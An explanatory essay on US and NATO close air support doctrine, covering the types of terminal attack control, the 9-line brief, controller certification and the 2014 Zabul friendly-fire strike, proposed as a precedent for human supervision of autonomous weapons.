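# Type 1, 2 and 3 Terminal Attack Control in Close Air Support, and What It Offers as a Precedent for Supervising Autonomous Weapons

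## Close air support and who may authorise a weapon release

Close air support (CAS) is attack by jets, helicopters or remotely piloted aircraft on enemy forces that are close to friendly ones. In NATO countries, the aircrew ordinarily may not release a weapon until a specially trained controller, usually on the ground with the troops, gives permission over the radio. Since 2003, US doctrine has had three "types of control" for this. In Types 1 and 2 the controller clears each attack separately, while in Type 3 one clearance covers several attacks within limits the controller has set. Type 3 is relevant to autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. With these weapons too, a person would decide once, in advance, about attacks whose details are not yet settled.

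The standard US text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), a doctrine manual for all the services. Under its definition, the target must be near friendly forces, and the mission must require detailed integration with their fire and movement. No fixed distance makes a target "close". A target three kilometres away may qualify if troops are advancing on it while their own artillery fires through the same airspace.

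A mistake in close air support can kill friendly troops because they are near the target. When aircraft bomb a bridge far behind enemy lines, planners have usually picked the target beforehand, and a bomb that misses will not land on their own infantry. At the front, the troops move, the two sides may be a few hundred metres apart, and a crew several thousand metres up may struggle to tell them apart. The Joint Chiefs of Staff attribute friendly fire occasionally to faulty weapons and often to confusion, when somebody misidentifies a target, sends or copies down a location wrongly, or loses track of who is where. A controller beside the ground commander can catch these errors because the controller knows where the troops are and where they plan to go next.

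The controller's job depends on radio. In the First World War, infantry signalled to aircraft with flares or panels laid on the ground, and crews replied by dropping notes. Pilots mostly attacked targets that intelligence had identified before take-off, or loitered over the front looking for suitable ones.

Major Brady (2020) argues that only some close air support missions need the level of control that crews and controllers typically apply. The mission is to affect the enemy in close support of a land force, while the procedures exist to reduce the risk of killing one's own side. Brady expects that confusing the procedures with the mission will cause serious trouble in a war against an equally capable enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow controllers to use these procedures for missions that are not close air support but still call for control of the final attack.

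### From the ground unit to the aircraft

Suppose an infantry company is taking fire from two armoured vehicles at the edge of a wood. The company commander is the supported commander, meaning the person the attack is made for. Under US doctrine, ground commanders have the final say over all supporting fire in their areas, and the commander at the lowest level is responsible for close air support unless a superior in the ground chain has kept that responsibility. The commander decides what to attack, in what order and to what effect, and whether to use aircraft at all.

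Ideally, the company is accompanied by a joint terminal attack controller (JTAC), a service member certified to direct aircraft in close air support. The JTAC exercises terminal attack control, which is the authority to control the manoeuvre of attacking aircraft and to grant them weapons release clearance. A forward air controller (airborne), or FAC(A), is an aircrew member who exercises the same authority from the air, either alongside a controller on the ground or for a unit that has none.

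Other people may have a better view of the target than the controller. A joint fires observer can pass target information to the controller, and troops or other crews can point a laser at the target to guide a weapon in. These tasks do not give them authority to permit the release, but the observer, like the controller, may call an abort at any time to prevent friendly fire or keep the aircraft safe.

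The aircrew choose their own tactics within the constraints the controller sets, and they are mainly responsible for recommending a suitable weapon. The controller can use the same procedures to direct an unmanned aircraft, whose crew sits elsewhere. If no controller is available, the aircrew may still attack in support of the troops, but they take on more of the controller's usual work of avoiding friendly and civilian casualties.

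To get aircraft to the wood, the controller needs the target's elevation, description and location, the position of friendly troops, and the effect the commander wants. Because aircraft take time to arrive, the request should go out as soon as the controller knows that effect and a rough location. A unit that foresees its need sends a preplanned request, early enough to be included in the order that schedules the theatre's air missions. The company cannot wait for that order, so it sends an immediate request to an air support operations centre, the Air Force body that handles such requests for the ground force. The aircraft sent is either already on call or redirected from a scheduled mission.

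When the aircraft arrive, the crew check in by radio and the controller describes the situation. The controller then gives the "game plan", which states at least the type of control and the method of attack. The method of attack determines whether the crew must find the target or mark themselves or may release on coordinates. Next, the controller passes the details in a standard message, the 9-line brief, and the two sides confirm that they mean the same target (correlation). The controller clears a release only after this confirmation.

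### Whose authority, and whose duty

Weapons release authority, the power to permit a weapon release, belongs to the supported commander, who delegates it to the controller before the attack and for specific engagements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the lowest-level commander to have this latitude, within limits set by the risk assessment. The supported commander remains responsible for every weapon expended, even after delegating the authority. A controller who clears a bomb on the two vehicles is therefore acting on the company commander's authority, and a delegation for that engagement does not by itself cover the next one.

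This division is easiest to see when the target is very near friendly troops. Doctrine calls a delivery "danger close" if friendly troops are within the distance at which the weapon has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of incapacitating a soldier. The supported commander must then explicitly accept the risk by having the controller pass the commander's initials to the aircrew. The initials identify who made the decision before the weapon is released. The commander also has the final decision on whether crews may release laser-guided weapons from behind friendly positions.

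The target must also be one that may lawfully be attacked. Positive identification is reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a legitimate military target under the law of war and the rules of engagement in force. It falls short of proof and often fails. The Joint Chiefs of Staff name failure of positive identification as the primary cause of collateral damage, the unintended harm to civilians and to objects that are not lawful targets. They also ask a controller or planner to consider whether civilians or protected objects are within reach of the weapon's effects, and whether another weapon or method of attack would spare them and still achieve the attack's purpose. If not, the remaining questions are how many people are likely to be hurt, whether that is excessive for the military advantage expected, and whether a higher commander should decide.

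Everyone taking part must make every effort to identify friendly units, enemy forces and civilians before anyone clears or releases a weapon. The call "troops in contact" means that friendly soldiers are under effective fire and time is short, but controllers and aircrew remain responsible for avoiding friendly and civilian casualties. A crew that has its clearance and then notices a family beside the vehicles must still decide for itself whether to release the weapon.

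### The 9-line brief

The controller reads the nine items in a fixed order and normally leaves out the line numbers, so the crew must know the order by heart. For the company at the wood, with two jets overhead, the brief might run as follows. The details are invented.

| Line | What it gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Initial point, the known place where the attack run begins (for helicopters, a battle position) | Maple |
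| 2 | Magnetic heading from that point to the target | 090 degrees |
| 3 | Distance from that point to the target | 8 nautical miles |
| 4 | Elevation of the target | 420 feet |
| 5 | Description of the target | Two armoured vehicles, edge of wood |
| 6 | Location of the target | Grid 384 265 |
| 7 | Mark that will show the target, or the laser guiding the weapon | White smoke |
| 8 | Friendly troops, by direction and distance from the target | South, 900 metres |
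| 9 | Egress, the way out after the attack | Left turn, back to Maple |

The jets' flight path helps protect the company. They attack from west to east and the company is to the south, so a bomb that falls long or short lands along the front rather than on the company. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend attacking parallel to the front in this way whenever the weapon could endanger friendly troops. The left turn then takes the aircraft north, away from the company.

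Lines 1 to 3 describe the run to the target, and a controller can shorten them for aircraft already circling above it. If the crew will release on coordinates, line 7 is "no mark". For a laser-guided weapon, line 7 gives the call sign of whoever is operating the laser and the pulse code that the weapon's seeker must match. Remarks and attack restrictions, such as the headings from which the crew may attack, follow the ninth line. The crew read back the elevation, location and restrictions, the items where a mistake is most likely to send a bomb to the wrong place.

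### The three types and the calls

In Type 1 the controller must see both the attacking aircraft and the target for each attack. In Type 2 the controller still clears each attack but cannot see the aircraft at the moment of release, or cannot see the target. In Type 3 the controller gives one clearance for several attacks within a single engagement, subject to specific attack restrictions. The type used depends on an assessment of the tactical risk.

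In Types 1 and 2, the controller says "cleared hot" to permit a release on that pass. This clears one aircraft unless the controller puts the word "flight" in front of the phrase, which extends the clearance to the whole formation. In Type 3, the controller says "cleared to engage", which allows the aircraft or formation to begin attacks within limits the controller sets.

Two more calls apply in all three types of control. "Continue" means the crew should carry on with the run but does not have permission to release. The distinction matters because the crew hears the call seconds before it would want to drop. "Abort" ends the attack before release. There is also "continue dry", for a pass with no weapon release, as in training or a low flight meant only to frighten. Controllers may say "cleared" only when they intend a real release, because a crew that half hears a transmission and catches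 that word may drop. Doctrine also forbids all non-standard calls.

### Becoming a controller and staying one

Each controller must individually earn the authority to clear weapons, and can lose it. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) defines a certified controller as one who has graduated from a formal school and filled any gaps in the initial training. To become qualified, the controller must also complete training for the unit's own missions, normally within 180 days, and pass an evaluation. A qualified controller stays current by keeping up the required practice. NATO's equivalent, the *Joint Terminal Attack Controller Program* (2018), sets minimum requirements so that one member's aircrew can rely on another member's controller.

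Both count experience in "controls". For NATO a control is at least one real or simulated aircraft attacking a surface target under the standard procedures, whether or not a weapon is released. The Air Force calls a control "live" when a weapon comes off the aircraft and "dry" when a real aircraft makes the pass without releasing. Some of the minimums are these:

| Control | U.S. Air Force, to certify | U.S. Air Force, every six months | NATO, to certify |
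|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 2, with real aircraft | 1, with a real aircraft at least every 12 months | 2, at most 1 simulated |
| Type 2 | 2, simulation allowed | 1, simulation allowed | 2, at most 1 simulated |
| Type 3 | 1, simulation allowed | 1, simulation allowed | 1, simulation allowed |
| Night | 2, at most 1 simulated | 1, with a real aircraft at least every 12 months | 2, at most 1 simulated |
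| Weapon released | 2 | 1 | 1, training munitions allowed |

NATO's full list, which includes laser guidance, helicopters and working through an observer, adds up to 23 items. The minimum is only 12 controls, six of them with live aircraft, because one control can satisfy several requirements. The Air Force also requires controls in towns, controls together with an airborne controller, and attacks that need fire to suppress enemy air defences. Its 9-line briefs must be complete, with lines 1 to 3 in full.

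Type 3 carries the lightest requirement in both systems. A controller can certify, and stay current, without ever having given a Type 3 clearance to a real aircraft. This is presumably because judging an aircraft's attack by eye is hard to reproduce in a simulator, while a Type 3 clearance consists mostly of planning and talking. Yet the controller gives up the most control over each attack under Type 3.

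Air Force controllers lose currency task by task. A controller who has missed the required night control may still direct aircraft by day, but needs a qualified controller alongside at night. After 24 months out of currency on any task, the controller must repeat the whole set under an instructor. NATO controllers need 12 successful controls in the past 12 months, with no gap longer than six months, and an evaluation within the past 18 months. Those unqualified for more than 24 months lose certification and must take refresher training.

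Deployment loosens these rules. The U.S. Air Force deploys only qualified and current controllers, but then treats them as current for as long as they are deployed and waives the 18-month evaluation. A NATO commander may likewise keep treating a deployed controller as qualified when the required practice is impossible in theatre. Combat may give controllers more practice than any schedule would, but on a quiet deployment a controller could be clearing live weapons some months after the peacetime rules would have required supervision.

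## Type 1 and Type 2: clearing each attack separately

Types 1 and 2 both require a "cleared hot" for each pass, but they differ in how the controller checks that the pass is safe. Under Type 1 the controller watches the aircraft and judges by eye where its weapon will land. Under Type 2 the controller relies on other checks, usually because darkness, cloud or distance hides the aircraft or the target.

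### Type 1, step by step

The controller at the edge of the wood can see the two armoured vehicles, which is the first requirement of Type 1. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff procedure, the controller then passes the game plan and the 9-line brief. The crew checks the coordinates against the area where it expects the target to be, and may notice a wrong digit, for instance because it puts the target in a lake. After the readback, the controller makes sure that the crew means the same vehicles.

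The crew reports "IP inbound" when it leaves the initial point to begin its run, if the controller has asked for that call. It calls "in" when it enters the final phase of the attack, before releasing any weapon. The controller can ask the crew beforehand to add the direction it is coming from, which makes the aircraft easier to find.

After the "in" call, the controller sights the aircraft and judges whether its flight path will put the weapon on the target and clear of friendly troops and civilians. The controller then answers "cleared hot", "continue dry" or "abort". A controller who needs a few more seconds can say "continue" first.

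The controller must withhold clearance until the aircraft has finished manoeuvring on the target. While the aircraft is still turning, it is not yet pointing where it will point at release, so the controller has nothing to judge. If the controller cannot find the aircraft, the crew may have to change its attack profile to become visible. Presumably that means flying lower or closer, where the enemy can also see the aircraft better.

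### Where an unguided bomb will fall

An unguided bomb leaves the aircraft with the aircraft's speed and direction, and after that only gravity and the air act on it. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb released in level flight at height h falls for a time t = √(2h/g), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and travels forward a distance equal to the aircraft's speed multiplied by t. If a jet releases a bomb at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) and a height of 1,500 metres, the bomb falls for about 17 seconds and lands about 3.5 kilometres ahead of the release point.

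The direction of flight therefore determines the line along which the bomb will land, and the moment of release determines how far along that line. At this speed, a pilot who releases one second late overshoots by 200 metres. At the wood the jets attack parallel to the front, so the overshoot carries the bomb further east, still well away from the company. A jet releasing from the right place would have to be pointing about 15 degrees too far right to hit the company, 900 metres to the south. A controller who knows the planned heading has a fair chance of noticing that.

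In a dive the judgment is slightly different, because the bomb falls below the aircraft's flight path. If a jet diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second releases its bomb at 1,000 metres, the bomb lands roughly 450 metres short of the point where the flight path would meet the ground. The controller should therefore expect the nose to point somewhat beyond the target.

Watching the aircraft is a coarse check. It can reveal a crew that is attacking the wrong wood or running in over the company, but it does little for the accuracy of the drop. A heading error of one degree moves the level-flight bomb about 60 metres sideways, and no controller could see an error that small from the ground. Some weapons can also turn sharply away from the aircraft's heading after launch, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff let the controller rule out such weapons for a Type 1 attack.

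The check fails completely for a bomb guided by GPS or by its own motion sensors (inertial navigation). Such a bomb steers toward the coordinates entered into it, regardless of the aircraft's position or heading. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore advise against using Type 1 control for these weapons, although they also say the three types are not tied to particular ordnance.

The vehicles at the wood are at grid 384 265. Suppose a crew swaps the last two digits and enters 384 256, which is the company's position, 900 metres further south. The jet could fly a faultless run from west to east, the controller could watch and clear it, and the bomb would turn right and hit the company. To prevent this, the controller needs to hear the coordinates that are actually in the weapon.

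### Type 2, step by step

In a Type 2 attack, the controller may be unable to see the aircraft, the target, or both. At night, a controller may see a burning vehicle but not the jet above it. If the target is behind a ridge, the controller may see the aircraft but have to rely on a drone's camera to see the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give troops in contact, night, bad weather, and releases from high altitude or long range as typical cases.

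The controller must either see the target or get accurate, live targeting information from a source that can, such as a scout, a joint fires observer, a drone or another aircrew. The controller has to consider how old and how accurate the information is. If it comes from a single remote source, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want it to go through the commander's staff, who can check that the target is valid.

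The brief, the crew's check of the coordinates, the readback and the confirmation of the target are the same as in Type 1. For an attack on coordinates, the crew must read the numbers from the weapon or the aircraft's system and may not change them afterwards. At the wood, the controller would hear 256 instead of 265 and could correct the error before the run began.

The crew then calls "in", early enough for clearance to arrive before the aircraft reaches the release point. If the brief restricted the direction of attack, the call must include the direction or heading. The controller answers with the same three calls as in Type 1, but without having to see the aircraft first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff still want the controller to make every effort to see the aircraft if the situation allows, because this adds a measure of safety.

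The controller can clear a whole formation, so even in Type 2 one "cleared hot" can cover more than one bomb, but only for attackers making the same coordinated attack.

### The Hog 11 exchange

The 2003 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual, *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Close Air Support (CAS)*, contains a scripted Type 2 attack. The enemy has dug in a T-80 tank, and friendly troops are in contact a kilometre to its south. The controller, call sign A3C, has verified the tank's location and arranged for a precision-guided bomb. When the aircraft, Hog 11, checks in, the controller announces that Type 2 is in effect and asks the crew to say when they are ready for the 9-line.

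The first three lines are "Mazda", "360 right" and "9.9". The run starts at a point named Mazda, and the target is 9.9 nautical miles due north of it. "Right" is an offset, meaning the crew may manoeuvre only to the right (east) of the straight line from Mazda to the target.

Lines 4 to 7 give an elevation of 450 feet, the description "T-80 dug in", the grid reference NB 865427 and no mark. A six-figure grid reference locates the tank only to within a 100-metre square. That is precise enough to show a crew where to look, but a bomb that flew to the corner of the square could miss a dug-in tank by a wide margin. A real attack on coordinates would need more digits, and a ten-figure reference narrows the location to one metre.

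Line 8 is "South 1000", with the warning that troops are in contact, and line 9 sends the aircraft out east to a point named Chevy. The controller then restricts the final attack heading to between 300 and 345 degrees, so the aircraft has to come in from the south-east.

The troops are directly between Mazda and the tank, so a crew that flew north would pass over them, and a bomb that fell short could hit them. The restriction keeps the flight path east of the troops. If they are treated as a single point, an aircraft on a heading of 300 degrees passes about 870 metres from them at its closest, and one on 345 degrees about 260 metres. That second distance is not a wide margin, and 345 degrees is far from the attack parallel to the front that the same manual recommends.

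Hog 11 reads back the elevation, the grid and the headings. The controller confirms them, asks the crew to report when inbound and gives a time on target of 45, meaning the bomb should hit at 45 minutes past the hour. The crew plots the coordinates on a map, preferably at a scale of 1:50,000, to check that they match the target's expected location.

The remaining calls are short. Hog 11 reports inbound from the initial point, and the controller answers "continue". The crew then calls "one minute", an optional warning that the "in" call is a minute away. The crew next calls "in south", and the controller replies "cleared hot". At 400 knots, the flight from Mazda to the target would take about a minute and a half.

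The controller does not have to see Hog 11 at any point in this exchange. From "in south", the controller learns roughly where the aircraft is, on the crew's word, but could not tell whether it was on a heading of 345 degrees, which would take it beside the troops, or 360, which would take it over them. Under the later rule on the "in" call, the crew would have to add more about its direction, and the controller could compare a call such as "in heading 330" with the restriction.

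### The same attack under Type 1

The controller would announce Type 1 and have to see the tank personally, whereas under Type 2 the controller can also rely on an observer's report. The 2003 version of Type 1 also required the crew to see the target or a mark before release, so line 7 would probably be a smoke round or a laser spot instead of "none". In later editions that requirement depends on the method of attack, which the controller chooses separately. If the guided bomb relied on GPS, the crew would need a different weapon.

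The largest change comes after "in south". The controller would have to find Hog 11, wait for it to settle on its heading, and judge from the direction of its nose where the bomb would land. There is little time to do this, and the aircraft may be far away. The 2003 manual notes that in level attacks from medium altitude, the release can come more than four miles from the target. At that distance, a 16-metre aircraft looks about a quarter as wide as the full Moon. In clear daylight a practised controller could spot it, but would find it hard to judge its heading to within a few degrees. So the crew would probably have to come closer and lose much of the protection that distance gives them from enemy air defences.

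### What the controller knows at the moment of clearance

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Sees it | Sees it, or has live information from an observer or sensor |
| Aircraft | Sees it and has judged its flight path | Has the crew's "in" call, with a direction if the brief restricted it, and may also see the aircraft |
| Where the weapon will go | Estimates it from the flight path | Relies on the coordinates read back or the laser guidance, and on the attack restrictions |
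| Friendly troops | Sees those nearby and relies on reports for the rest | The same |

The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against attaching a fixed level of risk to any type of control. Although the controller can see more in Type 1, they say that the GPS and digital targeting systems used in Type 2 "may be a better mitigation of risk."

Watching the aircraft does less to ensure accuracy when the bomb is satellite-guided. An unguided bomb from the jet at 1,500 metres lands 200 metres off for each second of error in the release and 60 metres off for each degree of error in the heading, and the controller can see only the larger errors. A satellite-guided bomb corrects for both kinds. Its accuracy depends mainly on the coordinates, which the controller can check by ear against the brief. A digital link that displays the aircraft's track and the spot its sensor is pointing at can also give the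 controller a better idea of what the crew is doing than watching a distant aircraft would.

These advantages depend on the data being right. A readback confirms that the crew received the coordinates the controller sent, but not that an enemy is at those coordinates. If the controller has the wrong location in mind, the aircraft can bomb the wrong people even when every later step of Type 2 is carried out correctly.

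### The B-1B strike of 9 June 2014

On the evening of 9 June 2014, a B-1B bomber dropped two 500-pound guided bombs on a ridge in Zabul province, southern Afghanistan, killing five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier. Burns (2014), in *Miscommunication blamed for deadly U.S. mistake in Afghanistan*, placed the strike among the deadliest friendly-fire episodes of the war. Major General Jeffrey Harrigian of the US Air Force led the official inquiry, which U.S. Central Command published as *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014).

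A US Special Forces team and Afghan soldiers had spent the day clearing a valley and were waiting for helicopters to collect them. Shortly before 19:50 one group, low in the valley, came under fire. Its leader sent several men up a nearby ridge for a better position, and they began shooting from the top. The controller was with the team's commander more than a kilometre away. The crew, circling about 12,000 feet above the ground, saw muzzle flashes from the men on the ridge and placed the flashes about 150 metres from the friendly position it had plotted.

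The controller told the crew that only friendly troops were marked by infrared strobes, small lights invisible to the naked eye, and that anyone else at that spot was an enemy. When asked whether its targeting pod showed any strobes, the crew said no. The answer was true but uninformative, because the strobes shine at wavelengths of 0.81 to 0.91 microns and the pod could detect infrared markers only between 3.3 and 5.0 microns. One of the men on the ridge had a working strobe on his helmet, and soldiers in the valley could see it.

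The pilots' night vision goggles could pick up strobes only to about 7,000 metres, and the bomber was more than 8,000 metres away. All four crew members, the controller and many others in the Air Force and on the ground believed that the pod could detect strobes. It could not, and the Air Force's publications did not mention this limitation.

The controller passed a 9-line brief at 20:01. Central Command's transcript marks the type of control, the method of attack and the first four lines as "not heard", so the type in use cannot be confirmed from the recording. The later clearance was "cleared hot", which is used for Types 1 and 2, not Type 3. Type 1 also makes little sense for an attack in the dark, by a high aircraft, with bombs that flew to coordinates. Type 2 is by far the most likely, but this is an inference.

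Line 8 of the brief also wrongly put the nearest friendly troops 300 metres west of the target, when their last reported position was about 150 metres to the south-east. The controller later called this a mistake. The crew had just described the flashes as "300 for 150 meters", meaning a bearing of 300 degrees from the troops and a range of 150 metres. Perhaps the controller mistook the bearing for a distance, but that is a guess.

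For the new position to be right, the group in the valley would have had to move about 400 metres, past an enemy-held ridge, within about ten minutes and under fire. Nobody questioned this, although the old position was still on the crew's pod display. The crew sketched the positions on a card instead of entering them into its mapping software.

The bomber then took about 20 minutes and four passes to drop its bombs. On the first pass the crew prepared to bomb on coordinates, then realised it was supposed to find the target itself. Next the crew entered a wrong setting, so the weapons system could not assign bombs to the target, and the controller let the crew go back to bombing on coordinates. On the third pass the crew could not reach the controller by radio for clearance and did not drop.

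Another aircraft began to relay the calls. At 20:20 the crew called "in, final", heard "cleared hot" three times through the relay, and released two bombs. One hit the briefed coordinates, and a copying error in the readback put the other eight metres away. (The inquiry's summary gives the time of impact as 21:21, but its detailed account gives 20:21.) During the delay, the leader of the group in the valley had taken off his strobe to mark the low position and climbed the ridge to join his men, and he died with them.

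### Why the clearance did not stop it

The first step of Type 2, in which the controller must see the target or have accurate live information about it, failed. Harrigian concluded that the controller had not independently checked either the target or the friendly positions, and that it was unreasonable to rely only on an intermittent video feed from the bomber's own pod. Someone had reported over the team's radio that part of the group had gone to higher ground, but the people choosing the target did not share that report effectively. Harrigian found that the identification fell short of the "reasonable certainty" that positive identification requires.

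The controller and the crew agreed on the target. Both were watching the same flashes on the same ridge, so a further check that they meant the same place would only have confirmed the error. The controller's video came from the crew's sensor, and the controller's belief that the ridge held enemies rested largely on what the crew did not see. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already warned in 2003 that controllers must consider the timeliness and accuracy of remote targeting information. The advice to send single-source targeting through the commander's staff appears in the November 2014 edition, which came five months after the strike.

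"Cleared hot" came at the end of the chain and was a separate check, in which the controller could confirm that the aircraft was attacking the agreed place from an agreed direction. It was. The rule against releasing without clearance did work on the third pass, when the crew heard no clearance and did not release. The four passes also gave everyone 20 minutes to reconsider, but they spent much of that time on weapon settings and bad radio links.

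The crew asked once, six minutes after the brief, whether the friendly troops were still 300 metres west. The controller said they were and urged the crew to attack. Harrigian inferred that the person who asked had sensed something wrong. But the controller had made the mistake, and had not plotted anything on a map that might have exposed it.

Seeing the bomber, as Type 1 requires, would not have helped, since it flew the briefed path and its bombs went where the crew sent them. The Type 1 requirement to see the target might have stopped the attack, if the controller had no clear view of the ridge. But a person who can see muzzle flashes on a dark hillside still cannot tell whose they are. Knowing the position of the men on the ridge would have stopped the attack, but clearing each attack separately did not give the controller that information. The case is evidence against treating a human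 decision before each release as a safeguard in itself, for aircraft or for autonomous weapons.

Responsibility remained in dispute. The U.S. Air Force's *Investigation report findings released* (2014) attributes the deaths to communication breakdowns and misunderstandings between the ground forces and the crew. That fits the failure to pass on the move to the ridge, but not the exchange about the strobes. The controller asked a clear question about them and got a clear answer, which both sides misunderstood in the same way.

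Air Force Times' *4 airmen disciplined after June friendly fire incident in Afghanistan* (2015) reports administrative action against four airmen. The Washington Times (2014) reported that Lieutenant General Charles Cleveland, the head of Army Special Operations Command, cleared the team's commander and a master sergeant of wrongdoing, although Harrigian had called for charges against both "if warranted". The Air Force addressed the technical error sooner. On 21 June, twelve days after the strike, it sent all its aircrew a notice on what their equipment could and could not do to identify friendly troops.

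## How controller and aircrew agree on the target

Close air support has two methods of attack. In a bomb-on-target attack, the crew must acquire the target, or a mark near it, by eye or with a sensor before releasing a weapon. In a bomb-on-coordinate attack, the crew releases on the coordinates it has received and does not have to see the target. On its first pass over the ridge in Zabul, the B-1B crew prepared for a bomb-on-coordinate attack when it was supposed to make a bomb-on-target attack.

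The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a controller to combine any type of control with either method.

The choice of weapon does not determine the method either. A laser-guided bomb homes on laser light reflected from the target. If the crew points the laser itself, it must look at the target, so the attack is bomb on target. If a soldier or another aircraft points the laser, the crew only has to release the bomb where its seeker can detect the reflection, and the attack is bomb on coordinate.

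Bomb on coordinate saves time and exposes the aircraft less because the crew does not have to fly around looking for the target, but the coordinates must be accurate enough to hit it. Bomb on target works with rougher coordinates, which only have to bring the crew's eyes or sensor to the right area, and it suits vehicles that may move. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against working out precise coordinates for a crew that will look for the target anyway, because the delay may let the target escape.

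### The six combinations

| Combination | Who must see the target | Who must see the aircraft | Who supplies the location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, bomb on target | The controller; the crew must see it or a mark | The controller | The controller gives a rough location and the crew finds the aim point |
| Type 1, bomb on coordinate | The controller | The controller | The controller |
| Type 2, bomb on target | The controller, an observer or a sensor; the crew must see it or a mark | Nobody | The controller or observer gives a rough location and the crew finds the aim point |
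| Type 2, bomb on coordinate | The controller, an observer or a sensor | Nobody | The controller, often from an observer's or sensor's data |
| Type 3, bomb on target | The controller, an observer or a sensor; the crew must see it or a mark | Nobody | The controller or observer gives a rough location and the crew finds each aim point within the limits |
| Type 3, bomb on coordinate | The controller, an observer or a sensor | Nobody | The controller, once for all the attacks |

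The Joint Chiefs of Staff give a worked example of each combination, but two of them are probably uncommon in practice.

Type 1 with bomb on coordinate is the odder of the two, because the obvious weapons for attacking coordinates are GPS-guided bombs, and doctrine advises against using them under Type 1. That leaves mainly unguided bombs, dropped in good visibility when the crew cannot find the target.

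The manual's example has all of these features. A reconnaissance team is pinned down by a machine gun hidden in a field of tall grass 800 metres away. The only aircraft available is an F-16 flown by the junior member of a pair, with unguided bombs and ten minutes available. The controller doubts that the pilot could find a camouflaged hole in a featureless field, so he passes an eight-figure grid reference, which is precise to ten metres, and watches the run. The bombs land about 25 metres west of the gun. Both men can see the impact, so the controller changes the method to bomb on target and tells the pilot to aim 25 metres east of it. The type of control stays the same.

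Type 3 with bomb on coordinate is unusual for a different reason. A crew that cannot see a small target cannot tell whether its first bomb hit, so it has no good way to decide whether to drop another. The combination makes more sense when the target is large and unlikely to move. In the manual's example, a B-52 bombs a tree line for half an hour to disrupt the troops in it before an assault. The controller defines the line by two grid references about 640 metres apart, and the nearest friendly troops are 1,700 metres away.

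In Type 2 and Type 3 attacks on coordinates, the controller and the crew may both be relying on coordinates from a drone or a scout, without having seen the target themselves. In a bomb-on-target attack, the crew at least has a chance to look at the place and raise an objection.

### Correlation

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require correlation for every attack, meaning the controller must check that the crew has the intended target or mark. For bomb on coordinate, correlation is complete when the crew has correctly read back the elevation, the location and any restrictions. For bomb on target, the controller also has to establish what the crew is looking at.

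The quickest way for the controller and aircrew to agree on the target is to use a mark. A smoke round lands 30 to 45 seconds before the bomb is due, and the crew says "contact" to report that it sees the smoke. The controller then gives a correction, such as "from the mark, south 100", meaning 100 metres south of the smoke. There is no time for more, and doctrine accepts this as sufficient. The crew may therefore never see the enemy soldiers it is bombing, even though the method is called "bomb on target".

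Without a mark, the controller can talk the crew onto the target. In the manual's example of Type 2 with bomb on target, a scout is in contact with two armoured vehicles that the controller cannot see. The lead aircraft's crew points its sensor at the coordinates and reports a large crossroads with an L-shaped building on the north-east corner. The controller asks which way the short leg of the L points, and the crew answers "East". The crew then confirms that two vehicles are parked beside that leg, and the controller assigns the eastern one to the lead aircraft and the western one to its wingman.

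The Joint Chiefs of Staff want controllers to ask questions whose answers only the right place would produce, like the one about the short leg. A crew looking at the wrong L-shaped building might well have given another direction, but if asked only whether it could see the building, it could honestly have said yes. The question about strobes in Zabul fails this test, because the crew's pod would have shown no strobes on any hillside.

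The controller should also name the object, as in "the third vehicle is your target", because "that's your target" does not identify anything.

A laser can also mark a target, but the beam can spill past it, and a seeker sometimes locks onto the laser's operator, who is normally a friendly soldier. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore ordinarily keep aircraft out of a wedge ten degrees either side of the line from the target to the operator. Crews may not use a laser tracker as their only means of identifying a target. After the tracker finds the spot, the controller still has to ask the crew what it sees there.

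### What a readback can catch

The crew must always read back the target's elevation and location and any restrictions, and NATO procedure adds line 8, the position of friendly troops. In a bomb-on-target attack, only the lead aircraft has to read these back, unless the controller asks for more. In a bomb-on-coordinate attack, every aircraft that will release a weapon must do so, reading the numbers from the weapon or the aircraft's system.

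That last rule exists because a location passes through several steps before it guides a bomb. The controller takes it from a map or a device and says it over the radio. The crew writes it down and types it into the aircraft, which passes it to the weapon. If the crew reads the location back from its notes, the controller learns only that the crew heard correctly and can't detect a typing error. Reading it from the weapon's display checks the whole sequence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow the crew to read from the aircraft's system, which leaves the transfer to the weapon unchecked.

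Sending the brief as data means nobody has to write it down by hand, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that conversion between systems can change the last digit of a number. The last digit represents one metre in a ten-figure grid reference and 100 metres in a six-figure one. A crew that knows its navigation system is faulty should tell the controller and not read from it, and the controller and crew may then need a longer correlation.

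Elevation is on the list because bombs fall at an angle. If a GPS-guided bomb falls at 60 degrees to the ground and its programmed target elevation is 30 metres too high, it will pass 30 metres above the target and land about 17 metres beyond it.

### How far off the coordinates may be

Target location error is the difference between the coordinates produced for a target and its actual location. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sort it into six categories by horizontal error. The distances are stated at 90 per cent probability, so an error of 15 metres means a 90 per cent chance that the target is within 15 metres of the coordinates.

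The last column compares these distances with the accuracy of a JDAM, an ordinary bomb with a GPS guidance kit on its tail. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* reports that a JDAM should land within 13 metres of its target if everything works. If location errors follow a bell curve and are equally likely in every direction, the chance that the target is within a distance r of the coordinates is 1 − 0.1^((r/R)²), where R is the 90 per cent error. The column gives this chance for r = 13 metres, with R set to the largest error each category allows.

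| Category | Horizontal error | Chance that the target is within 13 metres |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0–6 metres | Over 99% |
| II | 7–15 metres | 82% |
| III | 16–30 metres | 35% |
| IV | 31–91 metres | 5% |
| V | 92–305 metres | 0.4% |
| VI | Over 305 metres, or a large elliptical error | Under 0.4% |

Category IV coordinates are too inaccurate for a single GPS-guided bomb against a dug-in tank. Even with an error of 31 metres, the smallest in the category, the tank has only a one-in-three chance of being within 13 metres of the coordinates. The bomb may hit the coordinates and still leave the tank intact. The controller would need better coordinates, or could switch to bomb on target and have the crew find the tank.

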